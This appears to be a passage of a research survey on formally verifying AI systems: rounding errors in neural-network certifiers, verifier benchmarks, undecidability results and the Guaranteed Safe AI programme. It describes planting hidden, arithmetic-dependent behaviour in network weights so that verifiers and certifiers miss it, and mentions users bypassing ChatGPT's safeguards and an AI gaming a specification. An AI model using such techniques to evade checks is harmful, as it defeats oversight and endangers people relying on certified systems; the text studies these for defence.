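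They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. One of the eight was β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Starting from a network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers built variants with a hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. Each variant is designed to classify 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. The verifiers had to detect the hidden behaviour on 100 images:

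| The hidden behaviour depends on | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, since those tools may have used wider intervals or happened to add the numbers in a different order.

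Someone has to plant this kind of behaviour in the weights, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary network goes wrong. The last row is also partly hypothetical, because none of the eight computing environments the researchers tried activated the hardest version. But on a graphics processor, a change in batch size was enough to activate the easiest version, which worked normally on ten images at a time and failed on single images. A hospital that downloaded such a network and tested it in batches of ten would see excellent results, then get wrong concentrations when it read vials one by one.

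### A verified certifier that issued false certificates

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a program that he and two colleagues had formally verified in 2025. A certificate is false if the running network violates it. The program uses Lipschitz certification, which certifies an image if the network's margin exceeds L × ε. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it never rounds, but its proof assumes that the network doesn't round either.

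L is a worst case over all inputs, so a certified image usually has margin to spare, which might absorb the rounding error. Murray tested this on three single-precision networks, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

The first search could use any image and any distance. It stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network, at distances from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. Changes that small don't matter in practice, but the false certificates show that the slack doesn't make certification sound. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the distances rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

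The second search was closer to normal use. It started from certified test images and looked for counterexamples with ordinary 8-bit colour values within each network's standard distance (0.3 for MNIST). It found no false certificates for any of the three networks. Murray concludes that such certificates are sound in practice for these networks, but only because their rounding errors happen to be tiny, which the certifier never checks. A search can also miss counterexamples, so this result is evidence rather than proof.

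Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel out almost exactly in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors in single precision about a million times larger than before. The certifier can't detect the change because the constants don't affect L. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard distance. It also refuted 204 (2.5%) of the certificates issued for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 370 (7.9%) of those for the altered CIFAR-10 network. The true numbers may be higher.

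Rounding therefore seems to pose little risk at ordinary distances for designers who train their own network and run it in single precision. They can't assume the same of a downloaded network, because a certificate based on exact arithmetic looks the same whether or not someone has altered the network.

### The repair and its cost

A larger value of L would not fix the problem. Rounding makes a network's output jump, and a jump between two nearly identical inputs exceeds L times their distance for any fixed L. Murray's solution keeps the L of the exact network and separately limits how far the running network can depart from it. Let m̂ be the margin that the running network computes. The new check is

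m̂(x₀) − L × ε − e₀ − e > 0

where e₀ bounds the rounding error of the margin at x₀, and e bounds it at every input within ε. The argument has three steps:

1. The exact margin at x₀ is at least m̂(x₀) − e₀.
2. The exact margin at any permitted x is at most L × ε lower than that.
3. The running network's margin at x is at most e lower than the exact one.

In the two-pixel label reader, the margin was 0.5, L was 4 and ε was 0.1, so the margin exceeded Lε by 0.1. If e₀ is 0.03 and e is 0.04, the certificate still holds. If both are 0.06, the check does not certify the photograph.

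To find e₀ and e, the certifier bounds the error one layer at a time. If the error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α limits how much the layer magnifies an existing error and β is the rounding error the layer adds. With α = 2 and β = 0.001 in every layer, the error is at most 0.001 after the first layer, 0.003 after the second and 0.007 after the third. The certifier must also show that no number becomes too large for the format, because the rounding formulas don't apply if one does.

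These bounds hold regardless of the order in which the network adds its products, so they avoid the problem Szász and colleagues identified. They cover a limited class of networks and assume that the hardware rounds each operation separately in the standard way, which specialised processors may not do.

The repaired certifier rejects every false certificate that the two searches found. On the altered networks it certifies nothing at the standard distances. Murray also measured certified accuracy on six networks that nobody had tampered with:

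| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

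For the last column, the certifier also runs each network in double precision before deployment and measures how much the single-precision results differ. The measured errors are usually well below the worst case.

Certified accuracy falls only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where it falls by more than half. Murray attributes the large drop to the task rather than the network's size, because the network that classifies 62 kinds of character has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, measured as a straight-line distance from zero, while the certificate covers a change of only ε. The input is about 207 times as large as ε for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times as large for the character network. A one-megapixel photograph has about a thousand times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same ε and similar brightness, its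 ratio of input size to ε would be about 30 times higher. This method would probably give the label reader few certificates.

Precision makes an even larger difference. In double precision, allowing for rounding removed no certificates, but in half precision the method certified nothing on any network. Designers often want shorter formats for speed, and Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips may favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

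Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, which he describes as the only other public tool that accounts for floating-point execution on networks of this size. Under settings generous to it, ERAN kept 99.6% of its certified accuracy on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four image networks. However, DeepPoly, one of ERAN's methods, was among those that missed two of the variants Szász and colleagues built. Anyone who claims that a tool is "sound for floating point" therefore needs to state which precision and orders of addition the claim covers.

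### From the Rocq proof to the Python program

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, including every numbered result in the paper. But the certifier that produced the results is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Murray checked that its exact-arithmetic core reproduces the verified certifier's outputs on the three original image networks, and audited the parts that deal with rounding. Language models helped develop the Rocq proofs and the Python code, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

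The Rocq proof also doesn't cover networks run in single precision in TensorFlow, a common setup in which the machine-learning library replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover this case, but only on paper, and ran the networks in the experiments with a different program. A hospital that ran a certified network in TensorFlow would be relying on the pen-and-paper argument.

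### Verifying the code of a network

Engineers could avoid some of these mismatches by verifying the program that runs, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can analyse floating-point arithmetic in C programs, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs. The programs range from single mathematical functions to neural networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which 450 programs are known to satisfy and 462 are known to violate. The verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program.

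| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on about 11% of the programs and wrong verdicts on about 3%. Most of the mistakes were false alarms, but PeSCo classified ten unsafe programs as safe. The average tool solved 42% of the programs that contain a single layer, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks.

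Some of the errors come from functions such as the exponential, because the C standard does not fully specify how a library should round their results. When the researchers supplied one library's code for these functions, almost all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo also gave more verdicts, but most of these were wrong.

The researchers all help develop ESBMC, which did best among the tools that made no mistakes, but they ran its published version unchanged. The table shows the tools' 2024 versions. Some had improved by the 2026 software verification competition, but not dramatically.

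The study also gives some reassuring evidence about the idealised model. The researchers translated networks from the neural network verification competition into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found using real arithmetic. The C programs also violated 206 of the 208 violated properties. This doesn't show that proofs carry over equally well, because a proof has to hold for every input, whereas a violation needs only one.

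### Experience with ordinary software

Engineers who verify ordinary software have dealt with the implementation gap for longer, and some of them publish what their proofs leave out. For the operating-system core seL4, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, among others:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the system in the right initial state.
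- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the assembly code manages its caches correctly.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the core.

These assumptions are part of the trusted base. According to the page, the part of the proof about how the core accesses its own memory also depends on people having listed all the necessary conditions. The proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover leaks through timing.

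The list has become shorter. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processor types an automatic tool now checks the compiled code against the verified source. According to the page, a list like this is useful because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. But someone has to do that review for each machine. Suppose the dosing assistant runs on seL4 and its camera writes photographs directly to memory. The proofs then apply only if the camera's driver can't make the camera overwrite the core, so they might no longer apply if the camera is replaced.

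Bugs in verified systems tend to be found at such boundaries. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. On a system safety mailing list, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted the paper's explanation that the bugs were in the specification, auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols.

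A shim in the dosing assistant might read a patient's limit from a message and pass it to a verified checker. If the shim deletes commas because English notation uses them to separate thousands, a limit written in the continental European style as "0,5" mg becomes 5 mg. The checker then correctly enforces a limit that is ten times too high.

The paper contrasts the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the many known ones in unverified systems, which suggests that the proofs worked. In a reply on the same list, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. The study doesn't make that comparison, so it supports the claim that verification removes bugs from the verified part, but not that it is the cheapest way to do so.

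Cedar is a language from Amazon for writing rules about who may access what. Its developers prove properties of a formal model written in Lean, but users run a separate, faster program written in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers generate random rules and requests and compare the answers from both.

The dosing assistant's designers could do the same with a verified model of the checker and the program the hospital uses. Nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand, because the model supplies them. But testing can still miss differences. If the two programs disagree on one random input in a million, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing the disagreement. The tests would also miss the comma problem if they passed numbers straight to the checker, bypassing the shim.

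### What an update does to a proof

A neural network certificate applies only to the weights that were verified, so the designers have to run the verifier again after retraining the label reader. They can keep the proof about the checker if they show that the new reader, like the old one, never outputs too low a concentration.

An old certificate may still be usable if the change to the model is small. For the two-pixel reader, the margin was h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 and never fell below 0.1 in the permitted region, where h₂ is at most 0.2. Suppose retraining changes the factor 2 to 2.4. The margin falls by at most 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so it stays at or above 0.02 and the reader is still robust. If the factor becomes 2.6, the margin can fall by 0.12, so the old proof no longer establishes robustness. The reader is in fact no longer robust, since the margin is −0.02 when the pixels are 0.6 and 0.4.

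The same reasoning applies to compression, which makes a network smaller by removing weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation). Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds the difference between the outputs of a network and its compressed version for every input in a region. If the original margin is at least 0.1 and compression changes it by at most 0.04, the compressed network's margin is at least 0.06. However, according to Murray, this method assumes that both networks compute with exact real numbers, so the rounding problem remains.

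If the new network is harder to verify, the verifier may also run out of time on photographs that it certified for the old one. The new network would then have fewer certificates, even though it might be just as robust.

Even when the weights stay the same, a new graphics processor, software library version or batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and so change the rounding. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic still holds, but a proof about the deployed network holds only if it covers the new order.

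A change in the verification tool can also affect confidence in an old proof. Manino and colleagues ran several years' versions of ESBMC on their 912 programs and found a sharp rise in wrong "safe" verdicts in 2022 and 2023. The cause was a programming error in one of the tool's algorithms, which nobody noticed until the researchers released the first edition of their benchmark. Anyone who had relied on those versions would have needed to check their results again. Later versions were better, but not steadily so:

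| ESBMC version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

Designers who moved from the 2025 version to the 2026 one would have avoided some incorrect verdicts but also lost many correct ones. If a tool also outputs a proof that a separate program can recheck, the result doesn't depend on the tool's version.

If someone changes a definition in a way that breaks a Rocq or Lean proof, the proof assistant reports an error the next time it checks the proof. No such error appears when a hospital installs new weights but keeps the old certificate. The designers can guard against this by recording in each certificate a digital fingerprint of the weights, together with the precision, library version and hardware it covers. The deployed system can then compare these with its own weights and settings at start-up and stop if they differ.

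## Which limits are matters of principle, and which of cost?

No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program would ever order more than 5 mg of a drug. This limit is mathematical, so faster computers and better provers won't remove it. But people often cite it against projects it doesn't affect, such as proving that one particular dosing program stays within 5 mg.

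### Rice's theorem

The limit comes from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose a procedure H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

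Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. "Never orders more than 5 mg" is semantic, but "has fewer than 100 lines" isn't. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For the 5 mg limit, the proof goes as follows:

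1. Suppose a procedure R correctly decides, for every program, whether it ever orders more than 5 mg.
2. Take any program M and input w. Write a new program N that runs M on w, discards the result, and then orders 50 mg.
3. If M halts on w, N orders 50 mg. If M runs forever, N never reaches the order.
4. R's verdict on N therefore reveals whether M halts on w. Since no procedure can decide this in every case, R cannot exist.

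For any other semantic property, N ends by running a program that differs in that property from one that never outputs anything.

The theorem means that every verifier fails on some program, but some programs can still be verified. For example, engineers can prove that the dosing assistant's release step respects the limit because the step is just a few lines that compare two numbers. If a sound verifier returns "unknown" for a safe program, the designers can rewrite the program in a form that is easier to prove. Compilers similarly reject some harmless programs because they can't check their types.

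Some true claims about individual programs can't be proved in a given proof system. One example, which no hospital would need, is a program that searches for a contradiction in the system's axioms and orders 50 mg if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never orders anything, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove this.

A real computer has finite memory, so a verifier could in principle decide these questions by examining every state. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so this is infeasible for an arbitrary program.

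### Can an accurate, trusted system match human reasoning?

A recent argument applies Turing's method to AI systems that judge programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may also abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
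- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its task is to determine whether a program halts on every input. Someone gives it this program, G:

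1. Run A on the text of G.
2. If A's answer is "halts", loop forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

If A answered "halts", G would loop and the answer would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives this answer. G therefore halts. "Doesn't halt" would also be wrong, so A has to abstain. But anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G halts, which solves a problem A can't.

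The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. It uses a program that takes two inputs, a program p and a record of A's computation. If the record is valid and shows A judging that p halts, the program runs p on the same two inputs and returns something different from p's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If there were a valid record in which A judged that this program halts, then the program, given its own text and that record, would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. Randomness doesn't help, because such a record would exist if A had any probability above zero of making that judgment.

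Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that A always finishes and never enters one. They also relax the accuracy requirement to calibration, which allows A's probabilities to be off by up to 0.25. Even then, if A always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but for which A always abstains.

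This proof depends heavily on the person's trust that A is accurate. Without that trust, the person can conclude only that if A is accurate, then G halts, and nothing in the argument prevents A from reaching the same conclusion. The person's advantage comes from the extra assumption, not from a better method of reasoning. If the trust is based on tests, the person's solution is no more certain than those tests. The same construction works on people. Dr Lee can't correctly answer the question "Will Dr Lee answer no to this question?", but a colleague who knows that she never answers wrongly can safely say no. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines in general.

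The theorem still applies to a system that abstains, because its definition of accuracy already allows abstaining. Such a system remains accurate and trusted, but people can solve some problems that it can't. This doesn't matter for the dosing assistant's checker, since the hospital only needs it to be right about doses.

The problem doesn't arise if A judges only programs that can neither run A nor examine its records, because then nobody can give it G. This restriction is harder to impose on a general assistant. Hospital staff might well ask the planner to review a script that calls the planner, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that such self-referential calls may be plausible for general-purpose systems. Training a new version of A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write another G for the new version.

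Whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps T can always be answered by running it for T steps, but this can take a lot of computing time. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program for which A must either run for almost T steps or abstain, although people who trust A have a short proof that the program doesn't halt within T steps. If T is 10¹⁵ and the computer performs a billion steps a second, A needs more than eleven days to answer.

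### Certifying a system that changes itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further, arguing that a procedure can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

He begins with systems that don't change. He relies on Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs and on a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot for finite hardware. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no procedure can list all the logical statements true in every finite structure. A verifier can check one finite machine exhaustively, but it has no general method for machines of every size. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast in every case.

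A sound but incomplete verifier is still possible. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs that a particular statement holds at every size. For example, the induction on released orders described earlier works for a list of any length.

For systems that change, Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule Φ that turns the program x into its next version, Φ(x). He asks whether a procedure can decide, for every x, whether

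x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe

The formula holds if both versions are safe or both are unsafe. He assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and that Φ leaves it unsafe. He also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that what the next version computes depends only on what the current one computes. The formula then describes a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every program whether the formula holds.

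That much is correct. But Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no procedure can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if it is told that the current version is safe. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input. Φ keeps the program's answer for the input 0 and makes the program run forever on every other input. The next version is therefore never safe, so a procedure that always answers "no" is always right. The formula is undecidable in this example only because no procedure can determine whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes is already known.

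For some other rules of self-modification, no general test can determine whether a program that answers every input will continue to do so. Suppose the next version copies the current one, except that it runs forever on input n if the current version outputs 0 for any input from 0 to n. A program that answers every input will then continue to do so if and only if it never outputs 0, and no procedure can decide this for every such program.

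We can still certify a system that never stops changing. Suppose the dosing assistant's planner rewrites itself every night but can't alter the checker or the release step. The proof that no order exceeds the limit doesn't depend on the planner, so it covers every later version. The theorem doesn't apply because the nightly change never turns a system that respects the limit into one that exceeds it. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem but gives up some capacity for self-improvement. Here, the planner can become much better at choosing doses, but it can't improve the checker.

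He also discusses proof-carrying code, in which a system must supply a proof before it acts. The verifier then only has to check proofs, but the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Another option is to stop the system after each change until a verifier approves the new version, but the system is unavailable in the meantime.

Two of Gumbau Mezquita's other arguments depend on narrow descriptions of a verifier. The first concerns verifiers that examine a program's outputs for a finite set of inputs. Such testing can't prove that a program always behaves correctly, because it could misbehave on an untested input. But he applies this conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, including verifiers that read the code. Reading the code can establish a program's output for infinitely many inputs without running it, as with a program whose only instruction is "return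 0".

He also argues that having one AI system supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor must be as general as the system below it and must also change. A proof checker doesn't have to meet either requirement, because it can be a small, fixed program that checks proofs it could never have found, although it remains part of the trusted base.

### Proofs about the physical world

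These theorems concern programs, whose rules are known exactly. Sceptics of formal verification also object that nobody has a complete set of rules for a patient's body, or enough data about its current state to apply them. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to look for faults in the landing software, but they had no proof of how the atmosphere, the parachute or the ground would behave.

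Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, completed in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used testing library Hypothesis, objects that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

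Advocates of verification reply that engineers can design software and hardware so that the important properties can be proved, just as they can write programs that avoid the difficulties behind Rice's theorem. They can also choose narrower properties to prove. A proof that a synthesis machine never produces any sequence on a fixed list requires only a model of the machine and a comparison of sequences, though it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

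They also point out that engineers build reliable bridges from approximate models without simulating every atom. If designers had to supply a proof that a bridge follows the design rules, anyone could check the proof without trusting the designers. But those rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall, or an AI system searching for a cheap design that technically complies, might satisfy every rule and still produce a bridge that collapses. The proof would still be correct, but the rules would be an inadequate specification.

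Computer chips are a good test of these arguments because engineers design them to behave like mathematical objects made of ones and zeros. Even so, chip designers usually formally verify parts of a chip and test the complete design by simulating it on random inputs. In 2023, engineers reported that proving a double-precision division circuit correct took 7.5 hours of computing. Advocates note that designers only have to do this once, since the proof then covers every copy of the circuit and other proofs can use it as an assumption.

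Experience with chips therefore partly supports both sides. Designing for verification works, but proofs of whole systems still require a lot of resources, even where the rules are exact. This experience offers little evidence about proofs of physical safety, because a proof about ones and zeros doesn't cover the electrical noise or heat that can change them.

Other people's software creates a similar problem. Engineers can prove that the dosing assistant sends only correctly formatted messages to the hospital's laboratory. But they would need an exact model of the laboratory's server, including its faults, to prove that no message ever triggers an unknown fault in it.

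### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a general form for safety guarantees that includes the physical world. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Under the definition, the specification should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of including too much.

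The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing ever goes wrong, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computing time.

A simple version for the dosing assistant might use this world model. After a dose of d milligrams, the peak concentration in the patient's blood is d / V, where V is the volume, in litres, through which the drug appears to spread. Suppose the model assumes that V is at least 20 litres, and the specification allows a peak of at most 0.25 mg per litre. For every dose up to 5 mg,

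d / V ≤ 5 / 20 = 0.25

so the verifier can prove that the assistant meets the specification if no order exceeds 5 mg. This assumes that each dose starts from a concentration of zero.

The proof doesn't cover a patient with a V of 15 litres, whose peak concentration would be 0.33 mg per litre. The designers could extend the model to allow a V as low as 10 litres, but the highest permitted dose would then fall to 2.5 mg. That dose would give a patient with a V of 60 litres a peak of about 0.04 mg per litre, which may be too little to have any effect. Alternatively, the designers could assume that V is below 20 litres in at most one patient in a thousand and prove a limit on the probability of harm. The one-in-a-thousand figure would also have to come from measurements of patients.

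According to the proposal, testing alone can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating a model for ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. It also compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models in engineering, but bridge engineers also relied on measured loads and materials, and they never proved that a bridge couldn't fall.

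Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as part of a wider set of methods but thinks many papers claim too much for it. One of his objections is that even a fairly small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. This is a serious objection to verifying the model itself, but it has less force if the designers verify only the gateway and the checker.

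He also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers examine specific threats directly. The dosing example shows that he is right about the need to check the model, since the proof depends entirely on the assumption about V. The formal version still has some value because it gives doctors a specific number to check and shows how the permitted dose changes if that number is wrong.

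Hatfield-Dodds also objects to plans to use AI only to write verified software. He welcomes such software but doubts it can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks AI tools easily turn into agents, because a user can write a loop that repeatedly asks a tool which action to take next. A system built with a verified tool is therefore not necessarily safe.

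### The state of ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, is funding a programme called Safeguarded AI, which pursues this approach, with £59 million. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. According to the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the original 2024 plan aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

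In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would work on guarantees for particular applications. One of the two Oxford-led projects concerned AI that manages business processes, and the other concerned learning systems that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted such systems because the systems lacked safety guarantees.

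ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. It stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive without its help.

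The programme also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects were to continue to their scheduled end. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the changes do move the programme towards problems that are easier to model, because engineers can describe a firewall's program far more exactly than a power grid and its users.

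The results reported so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified possible uses. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. ARIA later invited proposals, due by 1 July 2026, from teams to build and verify security-critical components and from teams to attack them. The May 2026 thesis describes "credible proof points" as a goal to reach before the programme ends in late 2027, and it doesn't report a deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee. The central claim of Guaranteed Safe AI, that such guarantees can extend to physical outcomes, therefore remains largely untested.

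The thesis cites one encouraging precedent from HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can help keep attackers out of a physical machine's software, though it doesn't show that the helicopter can't crash.

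### Costs that are falling

One reason to return to verification now is that AI systems can search for proofs. This helps most when a proof is hard to find but easy to check. Ammann gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a controlled system settles down. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is never negative and falls at every step until the system reaches its target.

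For the pump described earlier, which halves the deviation x from the target drug level every minute, the distance |x| works as a Lyapunov function. An engineer can check this by confirming that |0.5x| is smaller than |x| whenever x isn't zero. For a power grid with a neural controller, engineers may be unable to write such a function by hand. Researchers can train a second network to produce a candidate and use a verifier to check it. If the candidate is wrong, the check fails, and the designers lose only the time they spent on it.

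Google DeepMind recently used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of the protocol that the messaging service Signal uses to encrypt messages. The four-week project found no new weaknesses in those parts, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. When the researchers tried older versions with known faults, the system identified the faults and could not complete the proof, which suggests that the specification wasn't trivially satisfied. The project didn't cover the whole app, it benefited from Signal's own earlier verification work, and people reviewed the key stages. Google didn't disclose the cost, so we can't tell from the project's length how much cheaper the proof was.

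### Sorting the limits

The obstacles discussed so far call for different responses:

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a semantic property for every program | Impossible | Allow "unknown", or write programs that are easy to prove |
| Being accurate and trusted while matching people on every problem | Impossible | Let the system abstain, or restrict its task |
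| Predicting the effect of every kind of self-modification | Impossible | Keep the part that enforces the property fixed |
| Verifying neural networks exactly, which is NP-complete | Expensive, probably always so in the worst case | Use approximate bounds and networks trained for verification |
| Allowing for floating-point errors in large networks | Expensive | Use higher precision or simpler networks |
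| Proving large ordinary programs correct | Expensive, but becoming cheaper | Use AI systems to search for proofs |
| Knowing which patients, photographs and attacks the system will face | Empirical | Measure, monitor and revise the assumptions |
| Knowing whether the specification expresses what people want | Depends on human judgement | Ask the people affected and test the specification on examples |

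The halting problem does not prevent designers from verifying a dosing checker, and the effort is modest for a program that small. Supplying facts about patients, however, is beyond even a better prover in principle. If a proof assumes that a drug spreads through at least 20 litres, no prover can determine whether the volume in the next patient is only 15, though a blood test after a small first dose might.

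## How can an outside researcher assess a published architecture?

An outside researcher usually has a paper to work from, and sometimes code as well. It is better to begin with the paper's claims than to rerun its proofs straight away, which can mean spending a week confirming a theorem that has little to do with those claims.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. List the claims in the designers' own words. Include the title, the abstract and any press release, because these often promise more than the theorems.
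2. Mark each claim as proved, tested or asserted.
3. Recover the definitions and assumptions behind it.
4. Rerun the proofs and inspect their axioms.
5. Look for a counterexample.
6. Compare the formal model with the code.
7. Report what remains unchecked, and why.

One sentence can contain several claims. In "The assistant never exceeds the dose limit, even with damaged labels", a proof might support the first claim and tests on forty photographs the second, so the researcher should mark them separately. A claim that rests on a citation should be marked as asserted until someone has read the cited work.

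For the third step, it helps to write each claim in the form E, C₁ ∥ … ∥ Cₙ ⊨ P. If the paper doesn't define E, that omission is already a finding. Assumptions may be in a theorem's conditions, in a tool's settings (such as a limit on waiting messages), or in a passing remark like "we treat each release as one step". This is also the time to test the specification, for example on deliberately broken systems.

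Proof assistants can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. In Lean, `#print axioms` does this, and most ordinary proofs depend on at most three standard axioms. Any other axiom needs an explanation. The entry `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap somewhere. An axiom that the designers added, such as "the reader never outputs too low a concentration", is an assumption about the world and belongs in E.

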